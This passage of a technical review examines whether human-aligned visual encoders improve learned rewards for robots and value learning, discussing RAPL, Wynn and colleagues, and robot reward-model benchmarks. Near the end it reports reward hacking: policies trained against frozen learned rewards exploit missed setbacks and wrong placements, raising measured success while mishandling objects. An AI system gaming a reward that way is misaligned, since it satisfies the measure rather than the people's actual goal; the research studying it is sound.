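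Policies trained on RAPL's reward succeeded about 70% of the time, about as often as policies trained on the true reward. No other learned reward produced a success rate much above 10%. These included direct reward prediction, which trains a network to predict reward from images using the same 150 triplets, and the same transport-based reward with five other encoders. With only 25 triplets, RAPL reached about 45%. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the study, also reports 58% with 50 triplets and 65% with 100.

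Direct reward prediction improved with 300 triplets, but RAPL did 75% better with only 150. A map of the image regions that contributed most to each embedding shows that direct prediction relied heavily on the robot arm and the background, while RAPL relied on the objects and the goal region, which may explain the gap. Direct prediction was much more competitive in a simpler two-dimensional environment.

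One of the five rival encoders had learned from 500 demonstrations to track progress through a task. In the two-dimensional environment, a reward based on this kind of encoder rose as the scene looked more like the goal, even when the robot broke the person's rule about how to do the task. Representing the task well was not enough when the person also cared how the robot did it. When Tian and colleagues removed the preference for grouping, so that only progress counted, the two rewards led to similar success rates.

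They also computed the rank correlation between the learned and true rewards over each video and averaged it across 100 videos. The "cluttered" task adds cubes that the robot should leave alone and varies the objects' colours, which don't matter. For the last column, the researchers learned the reward from videos of the Franka arm and applied it to a different arm, the Kuka.

| Reward | Franka, grouping | Franka, cluttered | Kuka, grouping |
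|---|---|---|---|
| RAPL | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Direct reward prediction | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Masked-image encoder, tuned on task images | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Masked-image encoder | −0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| ImageNet encoder | −0.09 | −0.02 | 0.12 |
| R3M (pretrained on first-person video) | 0.03 | −0.17 | −0.14 |

RAPL has the highest correlation in every column. But these correlations describe how reward rises and falls within a video, and to generalize as intended, a reward must rank whole runs correctly. A reward could follow the course of each run fairly well and still score a bad run above a good one.

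RAPL's reward still worked after the change of arm, which is a real distribution shift. Policies for the Kuka arm succeeded about as often with it as with the true reward, while success rates with the competing rewards were barely above zero. The correlations are less favorable to RAPL. Its correlation fell from 0.59 on the original arm to 0.47 on the new one, keeping 80% of its value, while direct prediction's fell from 0.38 to 0.31, keeping 82%. By this measure, both rewards lost about the same proportion, and RAPL was better on the new arm because it had been better on the old one.

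In the two-dimensional grouping task, success even rose after a change of body, from about 60% to about 80%. The encoder did not prevent this gain, but the gain came from the new body, a longer stick that makes it easier to keep the objects together.

### What the triplets measure

The simulated person in these experiments ranked videos by the true reward. Each triplet therefore reflects only which video has a higher reward, and the encoder can satisfy it by representing reward alone.

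Suppose three videos have true rewards of 9, 7 and 2. An embedding whose only coordinate is the reward puts the second video at distance 2 from the best and the third at distance 7, as the triplet requires. The same holds for any three rewards, so this embedding would answer every RAPL triplet correctly. But it would place a slow, careful run and a fast, careless one at the same point if they had the same reward. A person asked which videos are alike would soon notice the difference, so answers to the questions in *SIRL* would reveal that the embedding misses it.

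RAPL's triplets therefore measure agreement with a person's preferences. Tian and colleagues define their problem using Sucholutsky and Griffiths' terms for human agreement. But they did not collect separate similarity judgments or score the rival encoders against them, so the experiment can't show whether an encoder with higher human agreement would have produced a better reward.

RAPL and direct prediction used the same triplets and starting network, but RAPL's reward also drew on ten expert demonstrations. The demonstrations can't explain RAPL's success on their own, because the five other transport-based rewards used them too and still failed, but they could explain part of its lead over direct prediction. A fairer test would give the encoder trained by direct prediction the same ten videos and transport reward.

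The policies received the simulator's true state, including object positions, rather than images. This sensibly isolated the effect of the reward, but it left out the difficulty real robots face in acting from images. The simulation does show that, when feedback is limited, it can help to use preferences to shape the encoder's distances and demonstrations to specify the goal.

### Twenty rankings from a real user

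The extended study removed two of these limits by using real preferences and policies that work from camera images. Tian and colleagues trained a Franka arm on 100 demonstrations for each of three tasks. The user wanted the robot to lift a cup by its handle, hold a bag of chips by its edges, and pick up a fork by its handle and place it gently in a bowl.

For each task, the user ranked only 20 sets of the robot's own attempts. RAPL learned a reward from these rankings and used it to produce 200 artificial rankings. Collecting that many by hand would have taken about a day. The researchers then adjusted the policy with direct preference optimization, which makes preferred behaviours more likely without reinforcement learning.

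The user judged the robot's behaviour in 15 random arrangements of each task. The table gives the share the user called good, and the last column averages the three tasks.

| Source of the rankings | Cup | Fork | Chips | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.27 |
| 100 rankings made by hand | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| RAPL, from 20 human rankings | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.67 |
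| Direct prediction, from 20 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.27 |
| Direct prediction, from 60 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| Task-progress encoder | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.37 |
| Masked-image encoder | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.37 |
| R3M | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.17 |

With 15 trials, a score of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.12, so most differences within a single task could be luck. Over all 45 trials, RAPL's lead over direct prediction from the same 20 rankings is about four standard errors, which is unlikely to be luck. Its lead over direct prediction from 60 rankings is only about 1.6 standard errors.

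This is the best evidence in the section that preference-tuned features help a real robot. It still doesn't separate human agreement from preference, because the user's ranking of the videos again defined which ones counted as similar. It is also a mild test of generalization. The objects and the robot started in new positions, but the researchers had also randomized those positions when recording the attempts the user ranked. They did not repeat the change of robot arm on real hardware.

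*Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (Mattson, Aribandi and Brown, 2024) studied rewards that must transfer between robot bodies when some of the demonstrations are poor. Earlier methods, designed for near-optimal demonstrations, struggled to learn features that generalized. The researchers then compared several ways of shaping the features with human feedback and found that these approaches guided the robot in qualitatively different ways.

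### When human agreement varies

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, come closest to running the test that the robot studies lack. They measured how closely each model agreed with humans separately from the reward, compared models with different levels of agreement, and checked what each one learned about unseen items.

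The items were 50 short descriptions of actions, such as paying for a coffee, stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or refusing to pay a taxi driver. One group of 200 people rated how similar pairs of actions were, with no mention of morality. Another 200 people rated the actions on ten scales, including morality, fairness, popularity and difficulty.

The researchers built similarity matrices for the same actions from 20 language models. They used distances between embeddings for 16 of the models and asked the other four, all GPT models, how related two actions were. Agreement with humans, measured by Spearman correlation, ranged from 0.06 to 0.40.

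A simple learning program then used each matrix as its fixed representation of the actions. In each of 1,000 rounds, it chose among ten actions drawn from 25 of the 50 and received a noisy version of the human rating as its reward. Afterwards it had to choose among the other 25 with no further feedback.

The program predicts the value of a new action from its similarity to the rated ones:

prediction = k · K⁻¹ · y

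Here y holds the known ratings, K the similarities among the rated actions, and k the similarities between the new action and each rated one. If there are two rated actions with similarity c to each other, the new action has the same similarity k to both, and each action has a similarity of 1 with itself, the formula becomes k·(y₁ + y₂)/(1 + c).

Suppose two old actions are both rated 1, a new action's similarity to each of them (k) is 0.6, and their similarity to each other (c) is 0.5. The predicted rating for the new action is then 0.8. A model that underestimates k by 0.3 predicts 0.4, while one that underestimates c by 0.3 predicts 1.0, so the first error is twice as large. Wynn and colleagues argue that this holds more generally, so agreement about how new actions relate to old ones should matter more than agreement about how the old ones relate to each other.

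The results mostly support this. The table shows how a model's agreement with humans, scored in three ways, correlates with the average rating of the actions it chose from the unseen set.

| Rating used as the reward | All pairs of actions | Seen pairs only | Seen–unseen pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Integrity | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Loyalty | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
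| Social status | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Compassion | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Popularity | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Honesty | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Fairness | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Enjoyability | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Difficulty | −0.24 | −0.48 | −0.06 |

For nine of the ten ratings, models that agreed more with people about similarity chose better among unseen actions. The last column is the highest for all nine. These results support the second and third links in the chain, because the similarity judgments came from different people than the ratings and did not mention any of the ten values. They also suggest that researchers can forecast a reward's accuracy better by measuring agreement with people about how similar the training situations are to the new ones than by measuring agreement on the training items alone.

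Difficulty is the exception, and Wynn and colleagues suspect that people differ too much in what they find hard for the average rating to reflect a shared idea. Another possible explanation is that people ignored difficulty when they compared the actions. The descriptions come from a collection about justice and mostly concern fair and unfair treatment, so people probably wouldn't judge stealing a coin and buying a coffee to be similar just because both are easy. If so, human agreement helped exactly where similarity and reward depended on the same things, as in the example of the grouped and scattered objects.

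The statistical evidence is weaker than the study's p-values suggest. They are below 0.0001 even for a correlation of 0.13 in the learning phase, which would need nearly 900 data points to reach that level. There were only 20 models, so the analysis must have counted repeated runs of each model as separate data points.

The models also differ in more than human agreement. Training seems to matter more than size, since GPT-3.5 Turbo scored only 0.15 and one of the smallest embedding models scored 0.26. The four models whose names suggest they were trained on paraphrases scored between 0.26 and 0.32, and the three whose names suggest they were trained to match questions with answers scored between 0.06 and 0.20. Learning to recognize paraphrases may well teach a model what an action amounts to, which would help with both similarity and values. The study did not test whether agreement still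 predicts success among models that make the same information about the ratings available, and the first point in dispute depends on this.

Wynn and colleagues also changed agreement with people directly by blending each model's similarity matrix with a human one. Every model did better as the human share grew. This design removes the differences between models, but blending adds information as well as rearranging it, because the human matrix includes people's judgments of the actions used in the test. An encoder tuned on other actions would not have that advantage.

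As a control, the researchers replaced the human similarity matrix with one based on the length of each description. On unseen actions, the human matrix led to choices with an average morality of 71.3, against 51.6 for the length matrix, which is a weak baseline. When length itself was the reward, the length matrix should have scored higher, and during learning it did (80.4 against 70.2). On unseen actions it scored slightly lower than the human one (44.3 against 48.3), which the researchers attributed to its sensitivity to how they split the actions. The control confirms that an irrelevant measure of similarity is bad for learning values, but it is a poor guide to how much worse a sensible non-human measure would do.

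Higher agreement did not make learning safer by every measure. For morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty, models with higher agreement chose slightly more actions rated below 50 during the learning phase. The researchers found that the extra actions were rated just below 50 and that these models chose far fewer of the worst actions.

In another simulation, the researchers derived the similarities from the morality scores themselves, then gradually corrupted them. Below a certain level of agreement, the program did worse than one that ignored similarity and learned about each action separately. A badly matched encoder can thus be worse than none, because it leads the program to apply ratings to the wrong actions.

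The held-out actions were chosen at random from the same list as the training actions, so the study shows generalization to new items of the same kind, which is easier than generalizing under distribution shift.

### Tests in newer work

A harder test changes something that the training data held constant. When Hwang and colleagues swapped the colours of the cubes, many of their ordinary rewards failed. Their remedy adds people's reasons to their preferences, which gives the learner direct evidence about which feature mattered. *GIFT* also targets new situations, where a reward fitted to other states may assign arbitrary or misleading values. It ties the reward to the person's high-level intent and works with any method of learning the reward, from preferences to corrections. Both approaches use a person's purpose, which a general similarity score leaves out, and neither needs an encoder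 with high human agreement.

Rewards can also transfer between people without features shaped by people. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) pooled runs labelled by many users and, without using the labels, trained an encoder to predict how the robot's state would change after each action. They then froze the encoder, grouped users with similar preferences, and fitted one reward per group. In simulated walking and running tasks with sparse and noisy labels, the resulting policies served users better than a single shared policy or a separate policy for each user.

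By contrast, the autoencoder in *SIRL* performed poorly, though it also learned without human feedback. The difference may lie in what the two encoders had to predict. Training an encoder to reconstruct 2,037 numbers pushes it to keep information about all of them, while training it to predict the next change favours information about what governs the robot's motion. That may be most of what is needed to learn a reward from preferences about gait. The result shows that human-shaped features are not necessary here, but not whether they would help, because Kim and colleagues did not compare their encoder with one tuned on similarity judgments.

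Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, also use features shaped by preferences, but test them with wrong labels. Their encoder learns to separate preferred runs from the rest and combines the preferred runs into a single vector. The reward for a new run is the cosine similarity between its embedding and that vector. A mislabelled run has little influence on the vector if it resembles few of the others, whereas each wrong label directly trains a Bradley–Terry reward in the wrong direction.

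The researchers flipped up to 40% of the labels in six simulated tasks. Their reward correlated better with the true reward than two Bradley–Terry rewards did in every task and at every error rate. Policies trained on it also did better on average, though they did worse than policies trained on the simpler Bradley–Terry reward in 8 of 24 comparisons.

The larger gains in reward accuracy often had no effect on behaviour. In one walking task with 20% of the labels flipped, the similarity reward had a correlation of 0.81 with the true reward, while the simpler Bradley–Terry reward had a correlation of only 0.11. The policies trained on them scored 108.4 and 109.4 respectively. These policies learned from a fixed set of recorded runs, many of them by an expert. The learning method keeps a policy close to the recorded behaviour, so a bad reward could probably do little harm.

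## Whether robot policies do better on human-like encoders

The third point in dispute is whether better rewards lead to better behaviour. Robotics researchers can test this fairly directly by training a policy with each encoder and counting how often the robot succeeds. In their comparisons, the ranking of encoders depends heavily on how the robot uses them. But no robot study seems to have scored its encoders against human similarity judgments, so the argument that agreement with humans helps has to rest on related measures, such as accuracy on photographs that people have labelled.

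### The policy's eyes and the source of the reward

A robot policy can use an encoder to turn each camera image into a vector, then choose an action based on that vector. A visual reward function can also use an encoder to compute the reward.

A policy is trained, so it can learn to amplify the embedding coordinates it needs and ignore the rest, while a visual reward function uses the distances between embeddings as they are. Human similarity judgments are about distances, so agreement with them should help mainly with the reward, if it helps at all.

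Early work tested only the visual encoder. In *The (Un)Surprising Effectiveness of Pre-Trained Vision Models for Control*, Parisi, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022) trained policies on top of frozen encoders whose training data did not include the robots' environments. They used behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to copy an expert's actions and involves no reward. Every pretrained encoder did better than one trained from scratch along with the policy.

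Parisi and colleagues also varied what the encoder learned to ignore. One version learned to give similar embeddings to different crops of the same photograph, and another to differently coloured copies of it. Both kinds of training help recognition, but for control the colour-only version did markedly worse in three of the four domains, and the crop-only version did best on average.

They point out that recognizing an object means ignoring its pose, while a robot needs the pose to act. This is a reason to be cautious about encoders tuned on THINGS judgments, which people make mostly by kind of object. An encoder that mapped a mug to the same point whichever way its handle faced would fit those judgments well, but a robot could not use it to grasp the handle.

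*Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) gives an example of the same gap. On one group of simulated tasks, a policy with an ImageNet-trained ResNet had features that identified the task every time, yet it succeeded on only 37.0% of attempts. With a DINOv2 transformer of about the same size, the policy succeeded on 95.8%. The two encoders differ in both architecture and pretraining, so the comparison can't show which difference supplied the missing detail.

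### Fourteen encoders and three ways of learning

Hu and colleagues tested both uses with 14 frozen encoders on 21 simulated tasks, such as opening a door or hammering a nail. They trained policies by reinforcement learning on the simulator's own reward, by behaviour cloning, and with a visual reward function.

Reinforcement learning on the simulator's reward gave results too noisy to rank the encoders. CLIP was among the best in one set of tasks and the worst in another. Repeating one set with different random seeds changed the success rate of R3M, an encoder trained on first-person videos of people, by about 25 points.

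Results were steadier with behaviour cloning. R3M did best there, and VICRegL, which had trained only on ImageNet photographs, was close behind. In the five kitchen tasks, the success rate correlated at −0.78 with the error of a linear probe trained to read object locations and joint positions from the embedding. This supports the view that when an encoder supplies a policy's visual input, success depends on the task information available in the embedding.

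The encoders ranked differently with the visual reward function. R3M fell to second worst, with a success rate of 25%. The masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of photographs, scored close to zero. The encoders that did well, including MoCo v2, VICRegL and DINO, had all learned to give similar embeddings to different views of the same photograph.

In this test, the policy also used the encoder that supplied the reward as its visual encoder. R3M had worked best in that role, so its performance probably fell because its distances made a poor reward. The method also starts from a cloned policy and keeps some cloning throughout, which should reduce the effect of a bad reward, but the masked autoencoder still scored zero on most tasks.

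Hu and colleagues suspect that the masked autoencoder's embeddings all point in nearly the same direction. A small example shows why that would ruin a reward without destroying any information. Suppose every embedding is the sum of a shared vector of length 10 and an informative part of length 1, at right angles to it. Two frames from different stages of a task have informative parts at right angles to each other. Their cosine similarity is then

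100 / (100 + 1) ≈ 0.99

so their cosine distance is 0.01, where it would be 1 without the shared vector. The reward comes from smoothed optimal transport, much as in RAPL. With two frames per video and a smoothing strength of 0.05, the method would put 55% of the weight on the correct matches and 45% on the wrong ones. Without the shared vector, nearly all the weight would go to the correct matches. A policy or a linear probe can simply subtract the shared vector, so neither would be much affected.

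The study also provides evidence on whether better rewards produce better behaviour. On two tasks, Hu and colleagues measured how well the rewards from three encoders correlated with the simulator's own. The correlation was strong for MoCo v2, weaker for R3M and almost absent for the masked autoencoder, and the encoders' success rates followed the same order.

Supporters of better encoders would expect this, but the measurement is partly circular because these rewards come from a run by the finished policy. A policy that never opens the door visits few states where the true reward is high, and a narrow range of true rewards tends to lower the correlation. The failure may therefore have caused some of the weak correlation, rather than the other way around.

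### What nearest-neighbour accuracy measures

Hu and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet predicted success with the visual reward function very well (correlation 0.91). The nearest-neighbour method labels each photograph according to the labels of the photographs with the closest embeddings.

This result gives some support to the case for human-aligned encoders. People defined the ImageNet categories, and an encoder scores well on nearest-neighbour accuracy only if it places photographs with the same label close together. Sucholutsky and Griffiths argue that a label is a set of triplets. If so, nearest-neighbour accuracy is a rough measure of agreement with people. It also tests the encoder's distances without modifying them, which is how the reward uses them.

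The correlation covers only the ten encoders pretrained on ImageNet images. One of them, the masked autoencoder, has a nearest-neighbour accuracy of 27.4% and almost no success. A single extreme point can raise the correlation substantially in a sample this small. If the other nine encoders showed no relationship, a tenth that lay five standard deviations below their mean on both measures would still produce a correlation of 0.71. It would have to lie about ten standard deviations below to produce 0.91, so the masked autoencoder probably doesn't account for the whole result.

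A more serious problem is that nearest-neighbour accuracy may predict success simply because it detects whether an encoder's distances carry usable information, not because the categories are human. If all of an encoder's embeddings point in nearly the same direction, small disturbances can change which ones are nearest neighbours, and this can lower accuracy under any system of categories. Sorting the photographs by camera angle or background might have predicted success just as well.

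ImageNet categories also have little to do with the distinctions these tasks require. A cupboard has the same label whether its door is open or shut, but a reward for opening it must differ between the two states. ImageNet accuracy is also a doubtful guide to human similarity judgments, since Roads and Love found that newer classifiers were more accurate but matched those judgments no better. The correlation of 0.91 is therefore good evidence that the arrangement of an embedding matters to a visual reward function, but much weaker evidence that the arrangement has to be human-like.

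### Changes in light, texture and clutter

Hu and colleagues tested their policies in the same kind of scene they had trained in. In *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?*, Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2023) asked which encoders still work when the scene looks different. They used behaviour cloning to train policies on top of 15 frozen encoders in ten simulated tasks. They then tested the policies, with no further training, in scenes with changed lighting, changed textures, or one, three or nine added distracting objects.

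Encoders designed for robot manipulation lost their advantage when the scenes changed. R3M and VIP, another encoder trained on human video, comfortably beat standard encoders in the original scenes. After the changes, the best manipulation encoder ranked only seventh of the 15, and one manipulation encoder's success rate fell from about 40% to under 7%.

Burns and colleagues then looked for a property that would predict success in the changed scenes. One candidate was shape bias, which researchers measure by showing a classifier pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, and counting how often it goes by the shape. People nearly always go by the shape, more often than many image networks do.

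Shape bias, a human-like trait, was strongly correlated with robust performance for ResNets but hardly at all for vision transformers. Both findings are tentative because five of the 15 encoders lacked the classifier needed to measure shape bias, leaving ten divided between the two architectures. Shape bias also describes which category a classifier chooses, so two encoders with the same shape bias could still differ in which objects they represent as similar.

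For vision transformers, the best predictor was how well the encoder's attention picked out objects. Attention is the weight a transformer gives to each part of an image. The researchers scored this match with the Jaccard index, which divides the area shared by the attended region and the object by the total area the two cover together. If the attention covers 60 squares of a grid, the object covers 100 and they share 40, the score is 40 / (60 + 100 − 40) = 0.33.

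This makes sense for a robot that has to find an object in a cluttered scene, and transformers with high scores also held up best as the number of distracting objects grew. The comparison between the two measures wasn't quite fair, though, because the Jaccard test covered all the vision transformers, while the shape-bias test left out three that were trained by filling in hidden parts of images. At least one of these three did very badly in the changed scenes, and an extremely low result can strengthen a correlation.

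Burns and colleagues checked their finding on a real robot that had to pick up a screwdriver under new lighting and in new positions. The robot succeeded in 4 of 10 attempts with MoCo v3, an encoder whose attention separates objects well, and in none with MVP, an encoder designed for control. A two-sided exact test gives a p-value of about 0.09, so chance could plausibly explain the difference. Comparing only two encoders also can't establish which of their many differences was responsible.

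### Predicting success from a simpler task

In *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021) trained 240 encoders on simulated pictures of a robot finger and a cube. Each was a variational autoencoder with an embedding of only ten numbers. They then froze the encoders and trained 11,520 policies to reach the cube or push it to a target. They trained so many policies because reinforcement learning is noisy.

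The encoders had seen cubes of eight colours, and the policies had seen only some of those colours. This let the researchers separate shifts to colours that were new only to the policy from shifts to colours that were new to the encoder as well. They also replaced the cube with a sphere and ran some of the policies on a real robot.

When the colours were new to the policy but familiar to the encoder, policies did better if they had done better in training, or if a small network could accurately read the cube's position from the embedding. Neither measure reliably predicted performance when the colours were new to the encoder too.

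Accuracy on the same reading task under the same kind of shift did predict success. The researchers trained the small network on familiar images and tested it on shifted ones, and encoders that passed this test tended to produce policies that worked under the shift. The test takes about a thousandth of the computing needed to train a policy to reach the cube.

The relationship came mainly from the cube's position and rotation, which is unsurprising because a policy can't reach a cube if its encoder no longer indicates the cube's location. The result is useful because the prediction also held outside the simulator. In over 2,000 episodes on the real robot, encoders that scored well on the reading task tended to produce better policies. The researchers then picked 50 policies with high-scoring encoders and tested them on green and blue cubes. About 80% of these policies brought the finger within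 5 cm of the cube.

Träuble and colleagues also tested disentanglement, where each number in the embedding tracks a single property, such as colour or horizontal position. People describe scenes in terms of such properties, so a disentangled embedding is fairly human-like. Disentanglement was weakly correlated with success on colours that were new to the policy but not to the encoder. The correlation disappeared among encoders from which a small network could recover the properties equally well.

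This experiment comes close to testing the first point in dispute, whether a human-like arrangement helps when the available information is equal, and here it didn't help. But the encoders only supplied the policy's inputs, which a policy can rearrange. The experiment also used the simulator's true reward, so it didn't test rewards computed from distances. Disentanglement also differs from agreement with human similarity judgments.

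The proxy task is also limited in practice because it requires labelled images from the new situation, or at least a good guess about what will change. A developer could compute a general score of human agreement without either, but it would be a good substitute only if it predicted success about as well as the proxy task does.

### Fine-tuned encoders and newer comparisons

More recent comparisons include partly fine-tuned encoders. In *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025) studied agents that learn to predict the results of their actions and then practise on those predictions. They compared an encoder trained from scratch with DINOv2 and CLIP, each of which they tested frozen, with the last quarter of its layers fine-tuned, and fully fine-tuned.

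Jones and colleagues found that the encoder trained from scratch did best under mild shifts, such as unfamiliar objects in slightly different places. Schneider and colleagues had earlier reported the same for frozen encoders. But when Jones and colleagues changed the table texture, which had stayed constant throughout training, the agent with the encoder trained from scratch did worse than one acting at random. The agent with a partly tuned DINOv2 lost only 28% of its performance.

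Across the pretrained encoders, nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet correlated at 0.86 with performance under the hardest shift in the table-top task and at 0.92 in a driving task. For the Jaccard index, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.80. These figures appear to strongly support Hu and colleagues' measure, and they seem to conflict with Burns and colleagues' finding that ImageNet accuracy predicted little for vision transformers.

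However, the comparison is different. Jones and colleagues tested only two encoders, in three forms each. Full fine-tuning destroyed much of what the encoders had learned, so their ImageNet accuracy collapsed and the agents failed under hard shifts. The correlation largely reflects this damage, as the researchers point out. When they compared only the frozen and partly tuned forms, the pattern mostly reversed. Partial tuning lowered ImageNet accuracy but improved performance under the hardest shift in three of four cases.

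*Ego Guidance* (November 2026) compares six encoders in another role. The policy learns to choose actions and to predict the embedding of a future camera image. The encoder supplies only that embedding, and the robot doesn't need the prediction after training. The researchers tested the policies under seven kinds of shift, including changes in lighting, background texture and object layout.

| Encoder of the future image | Average success (%) |
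|---|---|
| SigLIP2 | 76.2 |
| Qwen-ViT | 75.6 |
| DINOv2 | 74.9 |
| Wan-VAE (trained to reconstruct images) | 60.0 |

The gap between Wan-VAE and the others is large. The order of the top three means little, because a separate experiment with SigLIP2, also predicting one future image, gave 74.3%. No encoder did best on every shift. DINOv2 led with sensor noise and changed layouts, and Qwen-ViT led with changed lighting and backgrounds.

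These results are consistent with the masked autoencoder's failure as a reward and the autoencoder's poor performance in *SIRL*, since all three encoders learn to reconstruct their input. But *Ego Guidance* doesn't test rewards, and it can't show that the better encoders helped because they were more human-like.

### The missing measurement

Existing scores allow a rough guess about whether agreement with human judgments helps robot policies. Before tuning in the AligNet experiments, DINOv2's agreement with people's odd-one-out choices was 8 points higher than SigLIP's. If this agreement strongly influenced robot policies, DINOv2 should have clearly outperformed SigLIP2 in *Ego Guidance*, but SigLIP2 was ahead by about one point. The comparison is loose because SigLIP2 is a later model than SigLIP and the encoders had an unusual role.

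Terminology makes direct evidence harder to find. Robotics researchers often use "human–robot alignment" to mean making an encoder treat a human hand and a robot gripper alike, so that a robot can learn from videos of people. This doesn't involve asking people which scenes are alike. *Frame-Level Temporal Alignment for Human-to-Robot Visual Adaptation* (2026), for example, matches human and robot videos frame by frame. The method improved success on 23 unfamiliar tasks with all four of the encoders it started from.

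*HARP-VLA* (2026) aligns human and robot data in a similar sense, but its experimental design is well suited to studying agreement with humans. It changes only the frozen encoder, keeping the policy network, demonstrations and training schedule fixed, and runs 75 episodes on each of 18 tasks, or 1,350 per encoder. The only addition needed would be a score for each encoder's similarity to humans, to test whether that similarity predicts success when the encoder supplies the policy's visual input.

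The nearest robot work on rewards is still RAPL, by Tian and colleagues, whose triplets came from preferences.

### Newer visual reward models

*Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026) explains that visual reward functions learned from video mainly rely on an encoder trained so that the distance between an image and the goal reflects the number of frames between them. This works when every step in the video brings the task closer to completion, but it gives the wrong reward if, for example, a robot drops a cup halfway through and keeps moving.

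Several newer reward models train a network on top of a frozen encoder instead of using the encoder's distances directly. ReWiND, a baseline in *Robometer* (2026), uses DINOv2 embeddings, and *Dream2Reward* (2026) builds on DINOv3. These rewards should depend less on the encoder's original distances.

*Rewarding DINO* (Krack, Jülg and colleagues, 2026) tested how far such a reward generalizes. The team froze a small DINOv3 encoder and used 24 tasks to train a network that takes a description of the goal and ranks pairs of robot states as the simulator's own reward does. The network ranked states well on familiar tasks, and rewording the goal made almost no difference.

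The model did much worse on a new goal for a familiar object. It had learned about opening a drawer but not about closing one, and it ranked 93% of pairs correctly for opening but only 51% for closing, about chance. Krack and colleagues attribute this to the simulator's reward for closing the drawer, which is mostly zero or one, while the model's reward varies smoothly.

That explanation is only partly convincing. The paper's accuracy measure excludes pairs with nearly equal true rewards. If the same rule applied here, most of the remaining pairs should have compared a successful state with an unsuccessful one, and a reward that captured the goal should rank those easily. The model did better on expert runs, where its rank correlation with the true reward was 0.72, compared with 0.94 for opening. The study used only one image encoder, so it cannot show whether a different one would have helped.

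Krack and colleagues also trained policies on eight of the familiar tasks, and here they limited the harm a wrong reward could do. The robot received the simulator's signal for success, plus a bonus at each step:

bonus = γ · φ(next state) − φ(current state)

Here φ is the learned reward and γ, which is at most 1, discounts future reward. With γ = 1, the bonuses over a run add up to φ(last state) − φ(first state), whatever happens in between. A robot that moves its hand towards a drawer and back gains 0.3 and then loses 0.3, so it can't collect reward by repeating the movement. In theory, such a bonus never changes which policy is best. The guarantee weakens when the camera doesn't capture everything that matters.

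Most of the eight tasks were solvable only with the learned bonus or the simulator's full reward, so the learned reward improved behaviour. But the success signal still defined the goal. The result shows that a learned reward can guide exploration, which is easier than specifying what people want.

In *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding*, Schaffer, Elkhayat and colleagues (2026) propose saving effort by computing a policy's reward with its own frozen encoder. A new attempt would score well if the encoder placed its final image close to the final images of successful demonstrations. Their robot places a cube in a container in 28 of 50 attempts, but they have not yet tested the reward. R3M's fall from best to second worst is a reason to doubt that a good visual encoder for a policy will automatically provide good distances for a reward. Schaffer and colleagues plan to check for this problem using near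 misses, such as a cube beside the container or still in the gripper above it.

### Picking a good run and rewarding each step

General-purpose models that accept images and text can also serve as robot rewards. *RoboReward* (2026) tested how well 22 of them graded finished runs on a scale of 1 to 5, and none was best on every set of robots and tasks. The broadest test so far, *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), compared 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. People had marked when each condition of a task became true and when it stopped being true.

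The top three evaluators were good at judging whole runs. When several runs of the same task differed in how much the robot had completed, each of the three gave its highest final score to the most complete run at least three quarters of the time. Random choice would have picked that run less than half the time.

They were much worse at detecting setbacks along the way. The table shows how often five of them detected real progress and real setbacks from a single camera, and how many of their reported setbacks were real.

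| Evaluator | Progress detected | Setbacks detected | Reported setbacks that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol (comparing two images) | 92% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (comparing two images) | 90% | 33% | 26% |
| VLAC-Cut | 92% | 27% | 28% |
| Robometer (4B) | 87% | 26% | 18% |
| RoboReward (4B) | 26% | 4% | 21% |

The last three are specialized robot reward models. RoboReward shows the difference between the two skills most clearly, since it hardly ever registered a setback but was among the best at filtering finished runs. In one video, a robot knocked over the shelf it was placing books on. Two of the nine evaluators shown for that run, including VLAC-Cut, ended with a higher score than before the shelf fell.

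Putting an object in the wrong place was especially hard to detect, and each specialized model missed at least half of these errors. The error looks like progress unless the evaluator checks the destination against the instruction. Similarly, an encoder that ignores how full a cup is can miss a detail that matters to the task.

Whether such errors affect the robot's behaviour depends on how engineers use the reward. Someone who uses it to pick the best of ten finished runs needs only the final scores to be in roughly the right order. A policy trained on the reward at every step can learn to exploit the setbacks and wrong placements that the reward misses. Liang and colleagues describe a study called *CriticHack*, in which training a policy against a frozen learned reward could raise both the success rate and the number of times the robot handled the wrong object.

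## Language reward models and the models they start from

Preference-based rewards are most common in training language models. To build a reward model, engineers usually take a pretrained language model, replace the part that predicts the next word with a part that outputs a single number, and fit the result to preferences with the Bradley–Terry model. The pretrained model acts as the encoder, though training usually changes its weights too.

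Researchers can therefore train different starting models on the same preferences and compare the resulting rewards. These rewards differ in what they favour and in how accurate they are. The studies below show that the choice of starting model affects the reward, but none of them scored the starting models against human similarity judgments, so they don't show whether agreement with those judgments matters.

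### Love and freedom

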